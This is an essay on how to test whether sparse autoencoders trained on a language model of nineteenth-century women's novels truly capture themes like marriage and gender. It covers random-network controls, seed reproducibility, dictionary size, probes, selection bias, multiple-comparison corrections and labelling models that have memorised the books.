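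The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that had activated that latent. In the larger models, descriptions of latents from the untrained and randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. Only the noise control scored near chance. A latent can therefore have a high-scoring description as long as the same word always produces the same vector, whether or not the network has learned anything.

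A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the input to a layer is a weighted sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so an SAE can search for the columns of WD just as it would for those of D. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments on word vectors, a small random network with such a step made the vectors easier to describe sparsely.

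The trained and random networks did differ in the kinds of latents they produced. To measure this, the researchers took the passages that activated a latent most and calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0 for a latent that responds to one token, 0.69 for one that responds equally to two, and 2.30 for ten. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents with both high entropy and accurate labels.

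The top passages for one latent from a fully randomised network mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. These names share the string "Stark", but the labelling model misleadingly described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

These results may be less worrying for a small literary model. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and randomised networks at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion. Bricken and colleagues had already found that label scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues' chess SAEs covered far more of the board when the underlying model was trained. Heap and colleagues reply that board games are a poor guide to language, because useful chess concepts need not be rare, whereas the words for most concepts are rare. The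 novels are language, but Mahran and Simbeck's model has only about 124 million parameters, so the concern may or may not apply to it.

Running the untrained-model control on the literary model would show how much of its average precision (AP) comes from single words. Suppose again that 120 of the 665 prompts are about men, and that "his" appears in 40 of those and in no others. A latent for "his" would have an AP of 0.333 × 1 + 0.667 × 0.18, or about 0.45. The published male latents average 0.309. An untrained network could easily have a latent for "his", so some of its latents might score higher than the trained model's average male latent.

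In a fully randomised network, nothing makes the vectors for "girl" and "wife" more alike than those for "girl" and "turnpike". The dictionary has fewer latents than the vocabulary has tokens, so some latents would probably cover several words, but the groups would be arbitrary. A latent that covers "girl", "wife", "niece" and "widow" would therefore be good evidence that the trained model had learned to group them. If the same latent appeared in the version of the control that keeps the trained embeddings, the embeddings would already group these words before the model uses any context.

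### Random dictionaries

A different control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with synthetic 100-number vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 planted features. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but top-k recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

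This looks encouraging for Mahran and Simbeck's study, which used top-k SAEs. But every type of SAE recovered mainly the most common features, which would not help with a theme confined to a few scenes. The ranking of SAE types is also unsettled. Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same SAEs on SynthSAEBench, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best at recovering that benchmark's features.

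The researchers then turned to the activations of Gemma 2-2B and trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so the SAE learns only when to use each one.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder responds to fixed random directions, so the SAE learns only each latent's threshold and what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

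The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
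| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen version were 88 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for the fully trained one. Top-k SAEs showed the same pattern, so their advantage on planted features did not carry over to a real model. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

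That conclusion is sound, but these SAEs learned more than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 represents a lot of learning. Fully trained SAEs also did significantly better than restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three runs of each.

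In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder is still trained freely. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and labels and AP depend only on that. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest comparison for a literary test, and its results were clearly worse. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had labels that were more than 70 per cent accurate.

For the literary model, a researcher could train SAEs with frozen random encoders on all eight layers and score them on the same 665 prompts. The best of 4,480 random directions in 896 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.12 with any particular feature's direction, so none could represent gender well. If one still reached an AP of 0.7 for male, the published 0.74 would mean very little. If none got above 0.4, training the encoder must have contributed to the published score.

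This control would not show what the example latent represents, because a good detector of feminine words would beat random directions just as easily as a representation of gender would.

### Repeated runs

If a latent captures something the model really represents, it should reappear in an SAE trained from a different random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both received the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

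The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents, and the figure was 30 per cent for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, an average of about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Latents found in more runs tended to have better labels, but some found in only one run also had very good labels. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.865, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

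In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents had a close match in at least 95 per cent of those runs, and about 10 per cent had one in at most 5 per cent. Silencing stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than silencing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents also responded more often to parts of words, capital letters and punctuation.

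The same researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, though labels could still score highly. Repeated runs therefore revealed a failure that label scores alone would not have shown, and a literary study would benefit from combining repeated runs with an untrained model.

A latent that does not reappear in other runs may still reflect real structure in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space but divided it up differently. They reproduced the effect by planting 20 features in a plane, and the SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features. If the model represented courtship in the novels this way, each run would produce different courtship latents, and a researcher who compared them one by one would wrongly conclude that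 the model had no stable representation of courtship.

#### How much text a reproducible dictionary needs

A closed corpus limits how much data an SAE can learn from. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2-2B activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

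| Tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even the SAEs trained on the least data scored close to the reference on reconstruction and on finding a concept with a single latent, so ordinary scores would have done little to reveal the low agreement. The true agreement could be even lower, because the SAEs seem to have shared a starting point. In two of the paper's three example pairs of latents, both latents have the same number.

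The novels have 7.6 million tokens, which falls between the top two rows of the table. But the literary dictionaries are smaller, with 4,480 latents, so they have at most about 1,700 tokens per latent. That is close to the figure of about 1,500 for a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents and 25 million tokens. Novels by ten women of one period are also less varied than web pages, which may help. Even so, a researcher should not assume that most of the 523 mapped latents would reappear in a second run.

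#### What to repeat

The SAEs need different random seeds, which Mahran and Simbeck's apparently did not have. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this is why another team could match latents so well between neighbouring layers.

*Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency, warns that setting the number of active latents too high can make latents unstable without making reconstruction look bad. It recommends trying several values and measuring agreement between runs at each. Mahran and Simbeck used 50 active latents throughout.

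Consistency across seeds also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with the older ReLU encoder had almost no unstable latents, but explained less of the variance than top-k SAEs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for every activation vector. Their dictionaries were 17.6 per cent more consistent across seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE.

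Retraining the SAE from a different initialization would show whether the example latent depends on the SAE's starting point. Retraining the language model as well would show whether the model reliably learns whatever the latent captures. The latent could pass both tests and still be a word detector, since many of the stable latents in GPT-2 were for single words and close synonyms.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

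A researcher's findings should also not depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. A drop in error meant that the new latent supplied information the smaller SAE had missed, while a rise meant that it mostly duplicated something already there.

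Larger dictionaries had latents of both kinds. Some of the duplicates combined several latents from the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Training an SAE to use few active latents favours the second arrangement, just as it can favour one blended latent for marriage and money.

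They also trained another SAE on a dictionary's directions to break its latents into parts. A latent for Einstein broke into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

"Wife" could work like the blue square. A small dictionary might represent it with one latent for women and another for marriage, while a larger one might have a latent for wives alone. On Mahran and Simbeck's map, that latent would link female with marriage, so the links depend partly on dictionary size. Mahran and Simbeck used larger dictionaries for deeper layers, which makes it harder to tell whether concepts become more mixed because of depth or dictionary size. Only comparisons among layers with dictionaries of the same size, such as layers 6 to 8, avoid this problem.

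Training dictionaries of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 latents on the same layer would separate the two explanations. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports a similar check on another specialised model. In the first layer, more than 80 per cent of the smaller dictionary's latents had a near-identical match in a dictionary twice the size, but in layers 3 to 5 only 55 to 65 per cent did. Average similarity in those deeper layers was still about 0.90, so the average alone can make a dictionary look more reproducible than it is.

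Even if the example latent represents gender, it could split into one latent for "girl" and another for "wife" in a larger dictionary, which has room to combine gender with age or marriage. Such a split therefore wouldn't show that the original latent detected only words.

### Supervised probes

None of these controls shows whether the model represents a theme that the SAE has missed. A probe can help, because it can combine all the numbers in an activation vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes on Gemma 2-9B's activations with probes limited to 16 or 128 SAE latents, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. It then tested whether adding the SAE-based probes to the set a researcher could choose from improved performance. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks,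 and average performance fell slightly. Adding the SAE-based probes did not help on average with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

An ordinary probe gives a rough upper limit on what an SAE can find. If a probe cannot tell passages about marrying for money from other passages about marriage, the model probably does not represent the difference in a form that an SAE could find, so missing it should not count against the SAE. If the probe succeeds but no small group of latents does, the problem is more likely to be the SAE's dictionary.

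A probe's score is a useful ceiling only if the test is strict. Mahran and Simbeck used 665 prompts, and their activation vectors have 896 entries. With more entries than prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers must therefore score the probe on passages it was not trained on, preferably from different novels. They should also run the same probe on plain word counts and on an untrained network, where the SimpleStories probes still had some success.

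The most useful example for the literary test is Kantamneni and colleagues' task of detecting whether a text mentions a living room. A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent was also more active on the English phrase "living room" than on any of its translations into 15 other languages. It therefore depended heavily on the English words, although it had looked like a latent for a kind of room.

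In their gender task, the latent that best identified whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women. A latent can therefore identify a concept very well by being inactive when the concept is present.

### Words for women or the gender of a person

For the latent that responds to "the girl" and "his wife", the controls would have these results:

| Control | If it detects feminine words | If it represents a person's gender | Does it separate them? |
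|---|---|---|---|
| Fully randomised model | A latent for one word probably has a counterpart, but one for a whole group of such words does not | No counterpart | Only from a detector of one word |
| Frozen encoder | Beats random directions | Beats random directions | No |
| New random seeds | Probably reappears | Probably reappears | No |
| Larger dictionary | May split into separate words | May split by age or marriage | No |
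| Probe on the same short prompts | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |
| New feminine words | Active on those it has grouped together | Active | Only from a detector of a few words |
| Identical words, different people | Same response | Response follows the person | Yes |

Token entropy also would not distinguish a latent that represents a list of words from one that represents a concept. If either responds equally to ten words for women, its entropy is 2.30. Spelling can raise entropy too, since GPT-2's tokenizer treats "Girl" and "girl" as different tokens.

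The last two rows, like the living room example, change the wording while keeping the meaning, or the reverse. Translation won't work for a model that has learned only English, but a researcher can choose the latent using "girl" and "wife" and then test it on "niece", "governess" and "dowager". The pairs should include close alternatives such as "the boy", "his horse" and "her husband". "Her husband" is especially useful because it contains a feminine word but refers to a man.

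A latent could pass all of that by covering a long list of feminine words. To rule this out, a researcher can measure its activation on a neutral word whose reference depends on the previous sentence:

| Passage | The visitor is | Nearest earlier person |
|---|---|---|
| The girl called on the gentleman. The visitor… | Female | The gentleman |
| The gentleman called on the girl. The visitor… | Male | The girl |
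| The gentleman had a call from the girl. The visitor… | Female | The girl |
| The girl had a call from the gentleman. The visitor… | Male | The gentleman |

A latent that responds only to feminine words should be active on "girl" and inactive on "visitor" in all four passages. One that carries recent words forward should be most active on "visitor" in the second and third passages, where "girl" is closer. A latent that represents the gender of the person mentioned should be active on "visitor" in the first and third. The researcher would need many such sets, with different verbs and nouns, so that the result cannot depend on one odd phrase.

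Before blaming the SAE for a failure, the researcher should check that the language model can follow these passages. If the visitor is a girl and the passage continues "The visitor took off", the model should give "her" a higher probability than "his". A probe trained on some sets and tested on others would show whether the activations at "visitor" contain the visitor's gender. Mahran and Simbeck's model may well fail both checks, in which case no latent could pass the test.

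The latent might also respond to "niece" and "dowager" but fail on "visitor", even though the model and the probe succeed. That would be good evidence that the model had learned which words refer to women and that this latent had captured that group. An accurate label would then be "words for women", and the model's information about each character's gender would have to be elsewhere in the dictionary or missing from it.

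## Circular reasoning and selection

A latent can pass every control described so far and still match a theme only because of choices the researcher made. The researcher chooses the novels, the themes, the test passages, the scoring rule and the latents to report. One who expects the SAE to find marriage in Austen can, without meaning to cheat, make each choice in a way that favors that result.

### The validation argument

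The case for testing an SAE on novels has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The themes that critics describe are in the novels.
2. A language model trained on the novels represents those themes.
3. If the SAE works, it will probably have latents that match them.
4. If the SAE doesn't work, such matches are unlikely.
5. The SAE has matching latents.
6. Therefore the SAE probably works, and researchers can place some trust in it on models whose training text nobody could read in full.

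Studies report evidence for premise 5, but the argument depends just as much on premise 4. An SAE can fail in many ways, but the most plausible failure here is that its latents only track which words occur. If the researcher's choices would produce matches for such an SAE too, premise 4 is false and the matches provide very little evidence. The reasoning becomes circular whenever a choice assumes that the themes will turn up.

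### Novels chosen for their plain themes

In the Austen version of their study, Mahran and Simbeck write that Austen's treatment of social themes makes her fiction "an ideal context for our analysis". Choosing books with well-known themes is reasonable, because a test needs answers that people already agree on. But a theme that fills a whole corpus is easy for any method to find, including a word count.

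Novels that share themes can also make a latent look simpler than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that single neurons in the language model BERT seemed to encode one simple concept in one dataset, but the pattern did not hold in others. Suppose a latent responds to promises. In courtship novels, many promises are engagements, so the passages that activate it most strongly would be about couples, and "marriage" would look like a good label. In sea stories, the same latent might respond to oaths and contracts.

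The BERT paper recommends testing on several datasets. For a closed corpus, this means scoring the chosen latents on fiction that was not used for training and in which the theme often appears separately from the things that usually accompany it. The researcher should also test themes that are minor in the training novels, such as illness, letters and debt, because a pervasive theme like marriage is the easiest for an SAE to find.

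### Concepts written from the themes

Mahran and Simbeck's eleven concepts are all themes of the novels. Their procedure can only assign a latent to one of these concepts or leave it out, so its results were bound to look like a list of themes from nineteenth-century fiction. Mahran and Simbeck see the reliance on a chosen list as an advantage because users can adapt the prompts to other subjects. That is a fair defence of a tool for exploring texts. In a validation test, however, the list prevents the procedure from returning a theme that the novels lack, so the test cannot detect that kind of error.

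The developers of the book-writing model mentioned earlier avoided a short, handmade list of labels because they thought it "would largely reflect researcher priors". They had a language model propose labels from 3,600 generated samples, then merged the proposals into 1,632 labels. A list that long can include many more labels that the researchers wouldn't have expected. But the labels now reflect the language model's tendencies instead of the researchers', and they still come from the same kind of text that the researchers are searching.

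Decoy concepts deal with the problem more directly. A decoy is a theme that is absent from the novels but goes through the same procedure as the real ones. Factory strikes and railway journeys would suit a model trained only on Austen, since they appear in Elizabeth Gaskell's fiction but not in Austen's. A researcher can check that they are absent because the corpus is closed. The prompts for a decoy should use words that occur in the novels, as in "The carriages followed one another along the line". Otherwise the decoy may fail only because its words are unfamiliar, which would make the real matches look better than they are.

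The decoys give an estimate of how often the procedure finds a theme that isn't there. Let m be the share of real themes that get a match, d the share of decoys that do, and g the share of real themes that the SAE genuinely captures. If the remaining real themes get accidental matches as often as the decoys, then:

m = g + (1 − g)d

g = (m − d) / (1 − d)

Suppose 15 of 20 real themes and 9 of 20 decoys match. Then g is (0.75 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 0.55, so the SAE has probably captured about 11 of the 20 themes rather than 15. The estimate is rough with so few themes, and it depends on the decoys being as easy to match by accident as the real themes.

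### Choosing and scoring on the same prompts

Mahran and Simbeck used the same 665 prompts to filter the latents, find the best concept for each one and calculate the published scores. The filter is the least worrying step because it counts how many prompts activate a latent without using the prompts' labels. It therefore doesn't favour latents that match a concept, provided that nobody adjusted the cut-offs after seeing the matches. Picking the best of eleven concepts for each latent does introduce bias, because the best match is partly due to chance.

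A latent that fires at random shows how large this effect can be. Suppose, as before, that each concept covers 120 of the 665 prompts, and that the latent fires equally strongly on 20 of the 665. On average, 3.6 of those 20 prompts will have any given concept, but if the eleven concepts are independent, the concept that matches best will cover about 6.5. The latent then fires on 5.4 per cent of the prompts with its "primary concept" and 2.5 per cent of the rest. This difference would disappear on new prompts, because the latent has no connection with any of the concepts.

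#### Separate data

The remedy is to divide the test material before looking at any results. The researcher uses one part to choose thresholds, latents and concepts, then scores those choices once on the other part. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend checks for leakage, where information from one part of the data gets into the other.

Leakage is a serious risk with prompts as short as these. If "His wife" is in one half and "The wife" is in the other, a latent for the word "wife" will pass the test in both. The researcher should keep all prompts that share a key word in the same half. With longer passages, the researcher should keep each novel entirely in one half, so that the same characters and scenes do not appear in both.

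#### Many comparisons

The largest dictionaries have 4,480 latents, so comparing each one with eleven concepts takes 49,280 tests. Even if none of the latents were related to the concepts, testing at the 5 per cent significance level would produce about 2,464 matches.

In a famous example of this mistake from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. It tests whether the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with whether each sentence is positive or negative. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, some correlations are significant at the 5 per cent level, even though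 the model has learned nothing about sentiment.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the dictionary above, each match would need a p-value below about one in a million. This is stricter than necessary when many latents respond to the same prompts, because their tests are not independent. Shuffling takes the overlap into account:

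1. Subtract each concept's chance level from its scores, so that common concepts have no advantage.
2. Shuffle the sets of labels among the prompts, score every latent against every concept, and record only the highest score.
3. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Accept a real match only if it beats at least 950 of the 1,000 recorded scores.

If none of the latents matches any concept, this rule has about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one false match. A researcher who wants a broad map of the dictionary may prefer to accept a few false matches in order to find more real ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) describes two ways to do this for economists who use SAEs to study survey answers and other texts. One limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. The other limits the probability that false discoveries exceed a chosen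 share of the total. Carlson's procedure uses a language model to describe only the latents that pass, and tests the descriptions on a separate set of texts.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes only matches due to chance. A latent for "he", "his" and "Mr" responds to prompts about men far more often than chance allows, so these corrections would not remove it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. A correction removes the effect in its sentiment example, but other effects are large compared with chance and no larger than those in a random network, so they need the untrained-model control.

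### Explanations found after the result

Mahran and Simbeck explain their weak link between marriage and love by the period's practical view of marriage, and cite George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, where love has little to do with a good match. A strong link would have been just as easy to explain. Elizabeth Bennet refuses Mr Collins, whom she does not love, and accepts Mr Darcy once she loves him. Mahran and Simbeck cite *Jane Eyre* for the connection between marriage and wealth, but its heroine also refuses a clergyman who does not love her and wants a wife for his missionary work. Thirty-seven long novels contain a scene to support almost any link between two common concepts. The weak link therefore tests the SAE no better than the hub that moved from male to female between the two versions of the study.

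Researchers can avoid this by fixing their predictions in advance. Psychologists adopted the practice, known as preregistration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate. For an SAE trained on novels, the researcher would deposit a dated document before training the SAE. It should name the themes, the passages, the scoring rule and the threshold for a match, and describe the results that would count as failure. Ideally a critic who will never see the latents writes the predictions. One might be:

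> In at least six of the eight layers, more latents will respond to both marriage and wealth than to both marriage and love, after adjusting for how common each concept is in the test passages.

Mahran and Simbeck's results could then have contradicted the critic. Carlson points out that a largely automatic procedure leaves the researcher few choices, so those choices are easy to register.

A prediction made in advance can still be a poor test. Anyone could predict, for example, that an SAE trained on these novels will have latents for male and female words. The most useful predictions are those that a word count would get wrong, such as that a latent will be active when Charlotte Lucas explains her engagement and inactive when a character loses money at cards.

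### Matches reported and misses left out

The main text of Mahran and Simbeck's paper individually lists the seven highest-scoring latents of the 523 that passed the filter. These show how good the best detectors are but reveal little about the rest. Readers would learn more from a list of the best score for every theme, including themes that no latent matched, and from descriptions of a random sample of latents, whether or not they relate to the themes.

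The book-writing study is more open about weak results. Its developers kept six mechanisms from a dictionary of 82,944 latents. They tested each by adding or removing latents and checking whether the model became more or less likely to choose a word that fitted the label. The best mechanism, for high-stakes conflict, had the expected effect in 79 per cent of cases. Another, for secrets and uncanny clues, had the expected effect in only 44 per cent. The paper reports that figure and softens the label accordingly. Even so, the six were selected through a long search, so they can't be taken as typical of the dictionary.

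Vague labels make selective reporting easier. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from two language models that experts had labelled by hand. They had only 235 different labels between them, and 101 latents were all labelled "plural nouns". McCann calls this descriptive collision, and measures it by how much a label narrows down the choice of latent:

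information = log₂ N − Σ (n / N) × log₂ n

N is the number of latents, n is the number that share a given label, and the sum runs over the labels. Identifying one of 722 latents takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves the equivalent of choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

These figures are probably worse than usual. Many of the labelled latents concern singular and plural words, so their descriptions were likely to overlap, and some latents in neighbouring layers may be the same feature found twice. But Mahran and Simbeck's labels are much coarser. The same formula, applied to the primary concepts of their 523 latents, gives about 3 bits out of 9, which is equivalent to leaving a choice among about 66 latents. Eighty of the 523 count as marriage detectors. If a critic describes a particular idea about marriage, a researcher can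 look through all eighty for the one whose passages fit it best.

To discourage this, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For each latent, the researcher finds several neighbours, which are other latents active on mostly the same texts. A judge then gets the latent's label and two passages, one that activates only this latent and one that activates only a neighbour, and has to pick the one that activates the latent. A label that fits both passages equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann has not yet tried the score on real labels, and estimates that it would need about 32 times as many judgements as an ordinary label score. That is feasible for a small dictionary if the researcher checks only the latents that supposedly match a theme.

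### Labelling models trained on Austen and her critics

Mahran and Simbeck labelled their prompts themselves, but most SAE studies use a large language model to name latents. When the corpus consists of famous novels, that model has already learned their themes in training.

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested how well OpenAI's models could recall 571 works of fiction. From each book, they took 100 short passages that contained one character's name and no other names, and hid the name. GPT-4 gave the correct name for 70 per cent of the passages from *Emma* and 62 per cent of those from *Pride and Prejudice*. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6 per cent of the time.

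More recent work gives no reason to expect the problem to fade in models newer than GPT-4. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered large amounts of text from both public-domain and copyrighted books. Some Llama 3 models had memorised certain books ten times as thoroughly as the researchers' most pessimistic estimates. The researchers could reconstruct a heavily memorised book by prompting the model with a single piece of the book's text.

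Labelling models have probably trained on literary criticism as well. When Chang and colleagues searched the web for passages from books still in copyright, many of the results came from study sites such as LitCharts and CourseHero, which publish quotations alongside summaries and notes. Such sites surely cover *Pride and Prejudice* too. A model shown ten sentences from the novel could recognise them and answer "marriage and money" because study guides give those as its themes. The label would then match the critics' reading even if the latent responded only to something unrelated to theme, such as semicolons.

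Chang and colleagues have some evidence that models take this route. They gave GPT-4 250-word passages and asked when each book was first published. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books it knew best, compared with 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. It most likely recognised the well-known books and recalled their dates. The evidence is weaker for questions about the passage itself. GPT-4 seemed better at judging how much time passes in a scene when it knew the book well, but the difference was not significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths instead. Naming a theme falls between these two tasks, because a model can either recall the theme or work it out from the passage.

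#### Labellers who do not know the novels

Removing the characters' names will not hide the source. The passages in *Speak, Memory* had no names left in them, and GPT-4 still supplied the missing name for most of those from Austen. A researcher can run the same test on labelling models, using passages from the training novels, and reject any model that supplies the missing names much more often than the 0.6 per cent baseline.

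Less famous novels would help. For books published before 1928, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results for sentences from the book was 0.74, so a model is likely to know Julia Kavanagh's fiction much less well than Austen's. But critics have written less about Kavanagh, which leaves fewer themes to test. Knowledge of famous books can also affect labels for obscure ones. When GPT-4 guessed a name wrongly, it was more likely to offer a character from a book it had memorised than from one it hadn't. A labelling model might similarly attribute Austen's themes to Kavanagh's novels.

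Human labellers are the safest choice. The best candidates know the period's language but have not read the novels, and it should be possible to find some for most of the ten authors.

If the researcher has to use a model that knows the books, they can use sham latents to estimate how much of each label comes from the passages. A sham latent is a set of passages drawn at random from the same novels. The labeller gets real and sham sets in mixed order and is not told that any are shams. Suppose it gives the label "marriage and money" to 10 of 50 real latents and 8 of 50 shams. The label would then mostly describe the novels rather than the latents. The researcher could not detect this problem with decoy themes, because a model that recognises Austen would avoid the label "railway journeys" without looking closely at the passages.

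### How much a match should change a researcher's mind

Bayes' theorem shows what these precautions are worth. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an SAE works and that it only tracks word counts. After a match, the probability that it works is:

P(works | match) = P(match | works) / [P(match | works) + P(match | word counts)]

This short form is correct only when the two possibilities start out equally likely. All the percentages in the next table are invented or calculated from invented ones. In the open test, the researcher knows the themes and looks for latents that fit them. In the blind test, someone who doesn't know which themes critics have found gets the passages for one preselected latent and a list of real themes mixed with decoys. A match means this person picks the theme the researcher predicted.

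| | Open test | Blind test with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the SAE works | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of a match if it only tracks word counts | 85% | 20% |
| Probability that it works, after a match | 53% | 80% |
| Probability that it works, after a miss | 25% | 20% |

For the open test, the probability that the SAE is good after a match is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 0.53. The researcher has learned almost nothing, because an SAE that only tracked word counts would very probably have matched as well. The blind test is harder for a good SAE to pass, but much harder for a bad one, so a match raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. The open test would need 13 independent matches to have the same effect. There are only eleven concepts, and their matches are not independent because concepts such as marriage, family, male and female are closely related.

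A miss in the open test is more informative than a match because it lowers the probability to 25 per cent. Studies that report only their best latents therefore leave out the most useful results.

Selection can also undo the benefit of blinding. Suppose the researcher runs the blind test on 20 latents and reports only that at least one matched. If the SAE only tracks word counts, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent, assuming the latents are independent. If the SAE works, at least one match is practically certain. The report therefore leaves the probability that the SAE works near its starting value of 50 per cent.

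In a real study, nobody knows these percentages in advance, but researchers can estimate the most important one, which is how often a method with no access to the language model succeeds. They can do this by running the same blind test on latents built from word counts, such as one that is active whenever "fortune" or "married" appears.

### Are known themes the wrong test?

Some researchers would object to judging an SAE by themes that people already know. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand. They point out that simpler methods have beaten SAEs mainly on tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model more sycophantic. SAEs have done better on tasks where the researcher has to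 find the concept, such as working out why people click on some news headlines and not others.

They also explain that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a text than the activations it was trained on, so a probe on the original activations has an advantage whenever the concept is known. But researchers must choose a concept before training a probe, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidates. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a supervised probe for a known target, and consider an SAE more compelling when a reusable set of detailed features makes discovery possible.

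On this view, looking for the theme of marriage in Austen's novels tests SAEs on the kind of task that suits them least. An SAE that failed might still be good at discovery, and even if it succeeded, a probe would probably have done better.

Peng, Movva and colleagues add that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once an SAE latent has led a researcher to suspect that surprising headlines attract more readers, the researcher can label the headlines for surprise without using the latent and test the hypothesis on those labels. It then doesn't matter if the latent missed some of the surprising headlines.

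This is a good argument about the discoveries an SAE makes, but checking them cannot reveal what it missed. If an SAE has no latent for surprise, the researcher never thinks to label the headlines for surprise, and the results don't show that anything is missing. Researchers need to know what was there to find to estimate how often this happens. With a corpus whose themes are known, they can make that estimate before using the SAE on text that nobody has read.

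The objection does affect how researchers should score the test. If the aim is discovery, the score should depend on whether someone who started without the list of themes would have found marriage by looking through the latents, not on whether a latent detects marriage better than a probe.

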